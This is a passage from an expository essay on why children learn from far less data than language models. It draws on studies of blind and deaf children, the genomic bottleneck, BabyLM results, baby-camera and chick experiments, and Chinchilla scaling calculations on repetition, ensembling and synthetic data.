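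Blind babies are often late to reach for objects and to crawl, so these results don't show that lacking sight has no effect. In a 1994 British study by Cass and colleagues, roughly a third of the children with the most severe visual impairment stopped progressing or lost skills in early childhood. Many causes of blindness at birth also affect the brain, and researchers often leave out children with other disabilities, which makes the remaining group look better than blind children as a whole. Touch also gives blind children a lot of information about shapes and how things move.

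The claim is much weaker for people born deafblind. Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, graduated from college and wrote a dozen books, but she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. Laura Bridgman, who learned English at a Boston school for the blind in the 1830s, lost hers at about two. Carol Chomsky (1986) tested three deafblind adults who followed speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Their English was very good, but none had been deafblind from birth.

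At LeCun's figure of about 11 waking hours a day, Keller had been awake for some 6,300 hours when she fell ill. At 12 million bits a second, her eyes had by then sent her brain about 2.7 × 10^14 bits, or 1.7 times the information in the text corpus. So if the raw total is the right measure, she had already received plenty of data. Children who are deafblind from birth would be a better test, but the most common causes, including CHARGE syndrome and rubella during pregnancy, often damage other parts of the nervous system. Many of these children acquire little language, and it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the missing data, the damage to the brain, or the difficulty of teaching them.

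Deafness gives clearer evidence. Gwern writes that deaf people are much worse at language tasks, but the main cause seems to be a lack of language they can perceive. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language on much the same schedule as hearing children learn to speak. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) studied deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language late. Those who had been born hearing and had spoken English first became far better at sign language than those who had had little language of any kind in early childhood. The second group had been able to see throughout childhood, so they had received nearly all the data in LeCun's estimate, but those terabytes of visual data didn't make up for missing a few million words at the right age.

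### Whether children choose better data

Children may also need less data because they help choose it. They can ask a question, pick up an object or walk over to something interesting, whereas a language model is pretrained on whatever text comes next.

In principle, a learner that can choose its data needs far less of it. Suppose a learner has to find the temperature at which a substance melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 tests on average before two of them fall within a degree of each other on either side of the melting point. If it can choose, it tests 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, so it needs only ten tests. Gwern accepts that an advantage of this kind could in theory account for the entire gap.

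Some experiments suggest that young animals and children benefit from control over what they experience. Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to guide their paws by sight and avoid a steep drop. The ones that rode didn't until they could move around freely. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-old babies a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The babies then explored that toy more than a new one and learned new facts about it more readily. Babies who saw it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and babies who saw it float tended to drop it, as if to test what they had seen.

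Gwern doubts that such choices are good enough to explain much. Children watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore a new game or computer largely at random, while an adult would be more systematic. But the repetition may be more useful than he allows. Horst, Parsons and Bryan (2011) read stories containing invented words to three-year-olds. Some children heard the same story repeatedly, while others heard different stories that used the same words equally often. The first group learned more of the words, perhaps because they no longer had to work out the plot.

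A bigger problem is that children don't choose most of the language they hear. Casillas and colleagues (2020) recorded children in a Tseltal Maya village in Mexico and found that adults and other children spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour. The recorded children still reached the main speech milestones at about the usual ages. They could decide what to pay attention to in overheard conversation but could rarely steer it towards what they needed to know. Active learning probably saves a good deal of data when a child is handling objects or asking questions, but it can't easily explain how children learn grammar from so few sentences.

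### What fits in the genome

The other possible source of data is evolution, but the genome holds only 0.75 gigabytes, far too little to list the strengths of the brain's 10^14 or more connections. Even one bit per connection, enough only to mark it "strong" or "weak", would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold. A full list would also have to identify the cells each connection joins. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits, so doing this once per connection would add more than 450 terabytes.

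Some animals have so few nerve cells that their genomes could list every connection between them. The worm *C. elegans* has 302, so a table with one bit for every possible connection would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million. The human genome is too small for such a table and has to produce a brain by some other means. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". Because the genome is far smaller than the brain it builds, evolution can keep only the behavior it can express as compact rules. In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, he credits these rules with letting animals perform complex tasks by instinct, without vast amounts of experience, as spiders do when they spin webs.

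Rules for wiring can be very compact. A 2023 atlas of the human brain distinguished more than 3,000 types of cell. Suppose the genome gave the probability that a cell of each type connects to a cell of each other type, using 8 bits for every pair. The table of 9 million pairs would take 9 megabytes, about 1 per cent of the genome. It could record that cells responding to nearby points in a scene should connect to each other, but not facts such as Paris being in France. The connection rule can apply across the whole visual field, because scenes have similar statistics throughout it.

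Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested the idea in artificial networks. Their "genome" was a small network that takes in labels for two cells in a larger network and gives the strength of the connection between them. They adjusted the small network until the large one it produced performed well on tasks such as recognising images. The small network could compress the large network's connections by several orders of magnitude, and the large network then worked nearly as well without any training of its own as a fully trained one. On the harder tasks, the large network also adapted better to new datasets. However, the small network first had to learn its rules from data, much as evolution did over many generations. The experiment shows that a compact genome can pass on a great deal of ability, but not how much of human ability was passed on this way.

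### A head start from architecture

A wiring plan can help even when the strengths of the connections are random. *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University, compared untrained networks with the visual cortex of people and monkeys. The researchers showed the networks the same images as the people and monkeys, then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's responses from each network's activity. Some of the networks were convolutional, meaning that the same small pattern detectors scan every part of an image. Others were either transformers or networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

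The convolutional networks predicted brain activity much better when the researchers gave them many more random detectors while pooling the results over larger and larger areas of the image. The same changes did little for the other designs. The researchers concluded that much of how the visual cortex represents images could emerge from its architecture, before experience tunes the connections.

This is good evidence that evolution could give vision a head start through a simple wiring plan. But the formula linking the network to the brain was fitted to recorded brain responses, so the procedure still involved some training. A network whose activity resembles the brain's also may not be able to recognise a cat, and the study didn't measure how much data the head start would save a learner. Engineers have used convolutional networks for decades, so today's machines don't lack this particular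 advantage. Nobody has identified a comparable wiring plan for language or reasoning, if one exists.

### Innate rewards

Evolution can also influence what an animal learns by shaping what it wants. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that AI researchers have paid too little attention to this. They usually train a network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next token. He thinks the genome may encode many specific reward functions, which determine what the brain treats as good or bad, and that these could explain much of why people learn from so little data.

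In his account, which draws on Byrnes's work, older parts of the brain contain crude innate detectors and responses. One might make a person flinch at something small that scuttles. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns to predict those responses. It learns to predict a flinch when someone says "there's a spider on your back", even though the innate detector can't process words. The genome has to specify only the simple detector, and learning extends it to everything the person later associates with spiders.

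Marblestone cites maps of cell types as evidence. The older brain regions contain a much greater variety of cells than the cortex, as we would expect if evolution had built many specialised reactions into them and one general learning system into the cortex. But the older regions also control breathing, temperature and hunger, which need specialised circuits too.

Innate rewards could improve the data a child gets, as well as shaping how the child uses it. Johnson and colleagues (1991) found that newborns followed a simple face-like pattern with their eyes further than a scrambled one. A preference for two dark blobs above a third would need very little of the genome, but it would make sure that a baby spends a lot of time looking at the people it most needs to learn from. Per bit of genome, preferences like this may reduce the data a child needs more than anything else that evolution provides.

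Nobody has measured how large that saving is, or written down more than a small part of the human set of rewards. Byrnes himself puts more weight on the brain's learning algorithm. Rewards also explain less about the later skills Patel asks about. An innate interest in faces and voices may speed up a child's first words, but it is harder to see which inherited rewards would help an adult learn to use a spreadsheet, apart from general ones such as curiosity and the wish to please other people.

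## What machines learn from child-sized data

A more direct way to compare learners is to give a machine about as much data as a child gets and test what it learns. Researchers have tried this with text, recordings from cameras that babies wore, and simulations of what newly hatched chicks saw. The machines did surprisingly well at grammar and recognising objects, but poorly at almost everything that depends on understanding how the world works.

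### The BabyLM challenge

The largest of these efforts is BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024).

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The organisers supply a collection of 100 million words, 28 million of them from transcripts of conversations with young children. Most of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants can use other text instead. They can also have a larger model write stories for their model or mark its work, but every word their model reads counts towards the word limit, and it can't copy the larger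 model's parameters or probabilities. A new track in 2026 mixes English, Dutch and Chinese.

The rules also limit repetition. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and repeated passes over the same text helped. Since 2025, a model in the main track may process at most 1 billion words in total, or ten passes through 100 million. The organisers thought hundreds of repetitions were implausible for a child, and even ten is generous, since a child hears most sentences only once.

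The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table combines results from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first round, with results that Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon collected in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

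| Learner | Text it learned from | BLiMP score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81 |
| GPT-2, a standard older design | 100 million words | 75 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84 |
| One person, on average | a lifetime's | 89 |
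| Majority verdict of 20 people | a lifetime's | 96 |

Llama 2 was trained on about 15,000 times as much text as the larger version of ELC-BERT but scored a point lower on BLiMP. So a network can learn most of what BLiMP measures from about as much language as a child encounters. But if that much extra text makes no difference, the test may be bad at telling good models apart. The organisers also removed every test sentence containing a word that appears fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection, so small vocabularies did not lower the small models' scores.

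### Which methods helped

Models in the BERT family learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 learns to predict the next word. GPT-BERT learns to do both. ELC-BERT, which fills in hidden words, scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Changing the training objective may therefore help more than using ten times the data, although the BabyLM challenge didn't limit how often models could repeat their training data in the year ELC-BERT entered.

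GPT-BERT has been hard to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that GPT-BERT, now a baseline, averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests with 100 million words, while the best new entry in that track reached 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, a new method that hid hard-to-predict words more often than easy ones narrowly beat GPT-BERT, by 58.3 to 57.3. GPT-BERT gained fewer than six points from ten times as much text.

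Entrants most often tried curriculum learning, which usually means presenting easy text first, but it has rarely helped much. Choosing text by the model's uncertainty, or by how much each example changed its predictions, worked better than using an order devised by people. This fits the idea that children need less data because they choose what to attend to, though these methods only select from a fixed collection and can't ask questions as children do.

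Other attempts to imitate childhood have been disappointing. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared English, French and German models trained on speech addressed to children with models trained on Wikipedia, and found neither kind of text consistently better. The organisers dropped the separate tracks for pictures and for teaching by a larger model, partly because so few people entered. No entry trained on captioned pictures had beaten the baselines, and no entry taught by a larger model had beaten the best text-only models.

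These failures suggest that adding one element of a child's experience isn't enough to make today's networks learn like children. They don't show that sight and teaching are useless to children, because pictures with captions are a poor substitute for a parent who points at a dog and says "dog".

### Where the small models fail

Bazin and colleagues think BLiMP makes the models look better than they are, because it tests common grammar. Linguists who believe that children inherit knowledge of grammar usually cite rarer cases. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who thought the rule was to move the first auxiliary verb, "is", would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children rarely hear questions that would show this simpler rule is wrong.

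In the experiments that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, networks trained on transcripts of children's conversations failed to follow the correct rule. On a newer set of tests built around such cases, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words and hardly beat chance at forming questions. Training it on 50 million words didn't fix this. Children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, so GPT-2 learned less from the same amount.

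Some designs do learn some rare grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that fill-in-the-word models from the 2024 round had learned a wide range of constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. The gap on question formation may be partly due to GPT-2's weaknesses.

The models do much worse on tests of world knowledge than on tests of grammar. EWoK, a test of world knowledge, includes questions like whether a piano that was in front of someone is on their right after they turn left. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) presents a model that scored 59.5 per cent after training on 100 million words, which was then the highest score on the main track's 2026 leaderboard.

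With 10 million words, there is barely any sign of such knowledge. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives scores for the official GPT-2 baseline:

- 50.6 on EWoK;
- 51.8 on a test of whether, for example, a new kind of animal inherits the properties of animals, where guessing gives 50;
- 19.1 on keeping track of what is in several boxes as things move between them. The 2025 version offered five answers, so guessing would give 20.

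*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats the EWoK and box scores as noisier than the grammar scores, so small differences between entries mean little. But noise can't hide a child's level of understanding, because a model that could reliably follow a toy from one box to another would score far above 20.

The small models don't learn words in the same order as children either. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the official evaluation, which tracks how well a model predicts each word during training and compares the results with the ages at which children learn those words. The correlation was negative for the GPT-2 baseline in the 100-million-word track, so the model tended to learn children's early words late.

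The most important failure concerns in-context learning, the best evidence that large models can learn efficiently. When the BabyLM organisers put instructions or examples in the models' input to test them, the models couldn't use them reliably. Earlier research found that the circuits for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 9 to 18 times what a typical person hears and reads by age 18. So GPT-6 Astra may learn a new game from very little experience, but nobody has shown that a network can acquire that ability from a child-sized amount of text.

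### Learning words from a baby's camera

A model trained only on text learns words without seeing or hearing the things they refer to. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one baby in Australia wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network on 61 hours of this video, about 1 per cent of his waking hours in that period. The video contained some 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents.

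Training made the network's numerical description of each utterance more similar to its description of a frame recorded at the same moment, and less similar to its descriptions of unrelated frames. The network received no labels showing which word named which object. If "ball" was often said while a ball was in view, the network gradually came to associate the two.

The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's recordings. It picked the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 categories, including ball, cat, crib and stairs. Guessing would score 25 per cent. CLIP, a much larger system from OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7 per cent. CLIP had over 10,000 times as many pieces of text, but only the smaller network had trained on scenes from this child's home, which gave it an advantage.

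The result shows that a child could in principle learn some names for things from simple associations, without inborn knowledge about words. But the network scored only 35 per cent when tested on 64 kinds of object in clean photographs from outside the recordings. A toddler who knows the word "ball" also recognises balls in shops and picture books. The network received typed words instead of sound, and it couldn't speak or follow instructions. It also processed frames separately, so it couldn't have learned much about actions such as throwing.

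*On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* extended the work to all three children in the same collection, using more than 500 hours of video and automatic transcripts. Several network designs learned to match words to objects from each child's recordings, so the first result didn't depend on one unusual family.

In 2026, researchers at Meta, Stanford and other institutions introduced a harder test, the EgoBabyVLM challenge. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that it uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and young children. Models that do well with tidy sets of captioned pictures did poorly with this footage, in which objects are often blurred, half hidden or not what anyone is talking about. The researchers take this as a sign that babies learn by different mechanisms. But a two-year-old has been awake for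 about 8,000 hours, eight times the length of the footage.

In November 2026, Princeton researchers reported training models on audio recordings from the first 1,000 days of children's lives, so the models had to find the words in a stream of speech for themselves. According to Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé*, results were modest until the researchers replayed short clips during training. The models then learned to recognise speech sounds and later thousands of words. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, adds that their vocabulary grew at the same pace as children's. Recognising a word by its sound is easier than knowing what it means, but this is still the closest match so far between a machine's progress and a child's.

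### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. Newly hatched chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see and try to stay near it. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raised chicks in bare chambers where the only object was a computer-generated shape on a screen, shown from a narrow range of angles. When the chicks had to choose in their second week between that shape, seen from new angles, and an unfamiliar one, most went to the familiar shape.

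*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) gave networks the same experience. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around it and recorded what it would have seen. They used these recordings to train vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. The networks received no labels during this training and learned to give similar descriptions to frames close together in time.

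The networks could also distinguish the shapes from new angles. The researchers concluded that the networks needed no more data than chicks, and the group had reported the same for convolutional networks in 2021. This is strong evidence against the idea that neural networks always need enormous numbers of images to learn to see. Networks that need millions of photographs may need them partly because they are trained on unrelated snapshots, which don't show how one object looks as the viewer moves around it.

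The test was easier for the networks in one respect, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images to check whether a network's descriptions distinguished the shapes. A chick had to recognise its shape and walk to it without being told anything. Pak, Lee, Wood and Wood (2023) removed the labelled training in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They put artificial agents in the virtual chamber and rewarded them for curiosity, so the agents had to move around and choose for themselves. They developed something like imprinting, but most recognised the shape only from certain angles, while nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones.

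This result seems to support the view that brains learn by a better method, but some of the chick's advantage may be inherited. A chick hatches able to walk and with an urge to follow its mother, while the agents had to learn to see and move at the same time, with a crude substitute for that urge.

### How equal the comparisons are

Children also get help that none of these data sets contain. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds heard a new name and correctly picked the one unfamiliar object among three more than 70 per cent of the time. Five minutes later, when choosing among several of the new objects, they did no better than chance unless the experimenter had given feedback earlier. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* discusses Jim, a hearing child whose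 parents were deaf and who had heard English mainly from television. At nearly four, he was far behind other children, but he improved quickly once an adult talked with him regularly.

A child who received only a stream of words, as a BabyLM model does, would probably learn much less than an ordinary child, so comparing the models with ordinary children puts the models at a disadvantage. But the models also benefit from text that is already divided into words and from designs that engineers chose after many trials. The first BabyLM round alone drew 162 models, and quoting only the winners leaves out the designs that did worse.

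The results suggest that matched comparisons shrink the gap for recognising objects and for common grammar, but they are much less favourable to machines on reasoning and conversation. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study in which models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing unhelpful conversation, such as an answer that is irrelevant or says too little. Patel's complaint about learning efficiency concerns abilities closer to reasoning and conversation than to choosing between "bark" and "barks".

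But the experiments match children only in the amount of data, not in the size of the brain. The version of GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words has about 120 million parameters, less than a millionth of the number of connections Knoche estimates the brain has. If larger learners need less data, as he and Gwern believe, these networks were at a severe disadvantage.

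## Whether bigger models and more computation can replace data

The case for scale and Knoche's explanation both work only if computation can replace data. Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold. This follows from a standard scaling law, but it applies to only one way of training. Other ways have already cut the data needed by slightly more than tenfold, using an enormous amount of computation, but they still need thousands of times as much data as a person.

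### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the law at DeepMind. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that the researchers adjusted until the formula matched their runs.

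E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink. If β is 0.35, halving the error from limited data takes about seven times as much text.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times as many parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

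The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots on one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla itself. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early.

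### How much data an infinitely large model would save

A budget is best spent when moving a little computation from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the error. Calculus then gives this condition, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives in full:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the error from limited size is about as large as the error from limited data. An infinitely large model would have no error from limited size. It could therefore reach the same total with less text, D′, letting the error from limited data grow to fill the space:

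B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Large models reduce the data needed 8.5-fold with DeepMind's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and 7.1-fold with Besiroglu and colleagues' 0.348 and 0.366. Patel's "factor of ~10" therefore slightly overstates the reduction.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives an error of 0.082 from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. An infinitely large model could match Chinchilla with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. That is still nearly 700 times the 280 million tokens that a typical person hears and reads by age 18.

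Most of the saving in data comes from the first increases in model size. The table applies the corrected constants to a model that starts with the best balance of size and data.

| Model size | Text needed for the same error | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 1/3.5 | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 1/5.3 | 19 times as much |
| 1,000 times larger | 1/6.3 | 160 times as much |
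| Infinite | 1/7.1 | Infinite |

Patel was responding to people who think making models 10 or 100 times larger might be enough. He assumes that today's frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, a twentyfold difference. According to the formula, a model 20 times larger would need about a quarter as much text.

An infinitely large model could learn from a thousand times less data only if both exponents were about 0.10, and from 100,000 times less only if both were about 0.06. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each exponent at 0.02, so uncertainty about the constants is too small to allow savings that large. If the data exponent were 0.10, halving the error from limited data would take a thousand times as much text, and language models would have improved far more slowly than they did.

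### Where the limit doesn't apply

Patel's calculation starts with a model of the best size for its training budget. Developers often choose a smaller one because it is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) say in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that such models are now trained on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The model's error from limited size is then 0.173 and its error from limited data only 0.031, so an infinitely large model could match it with 91 billion tokens, about 175 times fewer.

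So the tenfold limit is too low for small models trained on huge amounts of text, and, as Knoche argues, developers use much of that text to keep running costs down. But 91 billion tokens is still over 300 times what a typical person gets.

The formula also becomes unreliable far from the runs it was fitted to, and an infinite model is as far from them as possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse as the predicted runs moved further in computation from the fitted ones. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs whose models had very little text for their size, because the errors were much higher than the formula predicted. For models with so little text, increasing the size may therefore save less data than the table suggests.

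Prediction error is also not the same as ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people predict the next token worse than even fairly small models do. A machine might therefore reason as well as a person while its error is still higher than Chinchilla's, and might need less text than the formula implies. But nobody knows which level of error, if any, corresponds to human reasoning.

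The most important restriction is that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants describe models trained in the standard way, on fresh text. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". They may be, but a machine trained differently can be too.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest change is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 900 billion tokens in total. In their formula, R passes through a text are worth this many times the original:

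1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4))

Extra computation can partly replace data by training a model on the same text repeatedly. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much text, and sixteen passes to one over 10.6 times as much, but no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16 times as much.

Even that is too optimistic for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found that the error starts to rise after too many passes, because the model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen it as well but removed most of those runs before fitting their formula. A later formula by Lovelace and colleagues adds a penalty for it, where U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes:

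L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is zero for a single pass through the text. It grows with more passes or a larger model and shrinks with more text. A very large network trained many times over on a small amount of text, as Gwern proposes, would therefore do worst unless something in its training prevents memorising.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that, with 100 million tokens and the earlier training recipe, the lowest error the formula allows is 3.35, at about 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point, using more computation on extra passes or parameters makes the model worse. They attribute this to settings that suited small runs and had not been adjusted for larger ones.

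The main setting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, less than a typical person encounters by age 18, and allowed unlimited computation. Larger models kept getting better, but the largest needed weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual.

But greater size soon stopped helping much. Kim and colleagues measured savings as how many times as much text a standard recipe, itself tuned to use repetition, would need to reach the same error. Their best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, saved 2.09-fold, and they estimated that an infinitely large one would save 2.29-fold. This is some evidence against attributing the brain's efficiency mainly to its number of connections, although these models were tiny by comparison.

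### Averaging many models

Kim and colleagues saved more data by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models start from different random parameters and go through the text in different orders, so each learns somewhat different patterns and makes different mistakes. Averaging keeps what the models agree on and cancels some of their errors.

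Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the researchers' estimate for a single infinitely large model. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and gave a 3.75-fold data saving. By their usual rule for choosing the number of passes, each model would have gone through the text 16 times, for 80 passes in all. They extrapolated that infinitely many models of infinite size would give a 5.17-fold saving.

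An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, because every member has to process the input. Kim and colleagues partly avoided this by having eight models generate text and training a single model on that text and the original text. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run.

They also tried the method on a skill taught after pretraining, which is closer to Patel's complaint about trained models. They trained eight copies of a fully pretrained, 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. The ensemble averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The researchers called this a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the model trained on the full set used another team's settings. Better settings and repetition alone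 raised the score of a single model trained on the smaller set from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, so a well-tuned run on the full set might have beaten the ensemble. The abstract of the conference version, Kim's *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (2026), omits the 17.5-fold figure.

In February 2026, Q Labs turned the idea into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest error on unseen text wins. Some tracks allow only short training runs, and another has almost no limit on computation. In the first two months, entrants cut the best error in the one-hour track from 3.402 to 3.195, mostly through many small changes to the network's design and settings.

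In March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens while using a tenth of the data. Each model learned partly from the predictions of the one before it and ran some of its layers several times. The run took about 44 hours on two machines with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. That is about 10,000 times as much computation as a standard single pass through the same text, which takes about 30 seconds on one such machine.

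A fairer comparison is with the computation needed to train on ten times as much text. If the model grows in proportion to the text, as the Chinchilla formula recommends, that is about 100 times the computation of the original run. Replacing the missing text therefore took roughly 100 times as much computation as training on it would have.

By late April, the record run used four machines for 68 hours, about three times as much computation again, and lowered the error from 3.045 to 3.001. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then found a way to get a varied set of models with less computation. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, much as Gwern proposes, and save a copy each time the model settles into a new solution. Gwern hopes the cycle will lead one huge model to a better solution, whereas this method averages the copies. At this size, individual copies from very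 long runs got worse, which is slight evidence against his idea.

After 256 passes, this method had reduced the data needed about 12-fold, measured by prediction error. After 960 passes, the reduction was 12.9-fold by that measure and 16-fold by average score on three tests of science and everyday knowledge. Nearly quadrupling the passes had therefore increased the saving measured by prediction error by less than a tenth. Baron and colleagues' results also show steep diminishing returns. With their improved recipe, increasing computation tenfold, from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP, lowered the error from 3.27 to just under 3.20. If error falls with more text at about the rate Kim and colleagues measured, about 25 per cent more text would have achieved the same improvement.

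The resulting models are also weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, the 960-pass ensemble scored 49 per cent, while guessing would score about 25. At Patel's rate, a person would encounter 100 million tokens of language by about age six or seven, so some wrong answers would be expected. But a child that age can also hold a conversation and follow instructions, which these tests don't measure.

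### Making new training material

Computation can also produce more training data. In the grid-pattern experiment that Knoche cites, Lee and colleagues used a file-compression program to choose patterns of suitable difficulty. Patterns that compress to almost nothing are too simple for the model to learn from, and those that barely compress are close to random noise.

This method requires by far the least computation of the methods. With a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 times and the same computation per token, it saves more computation than its 160 million tokens of practice use once ordinary training would take more than about half a billion tokens. The method saves computation as well as text, but only by a modest amount.

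Yang and colleagues' method of generating related documents, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, has a larger effect. They tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens of training, much more than Kim and colleagues or Q Labs used. At best, it achieved 60 per cent of the improvement from having 20 times as much text. If test scores follow the Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to having about four times as much text, not 12 times, because the first extra text helps most.

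Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an existing model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia. Training on 32 rewritten versions of each, along with the originals, reduced the amount of original data needed by a factor of 1.48. They raised that factor to 1.80 by splitting each document and inserting generated explanations of how each part led to the next, which produced one long document instead of many short ones. Generating the explanations took at least 100 times as much computation as one training pass through the original text.

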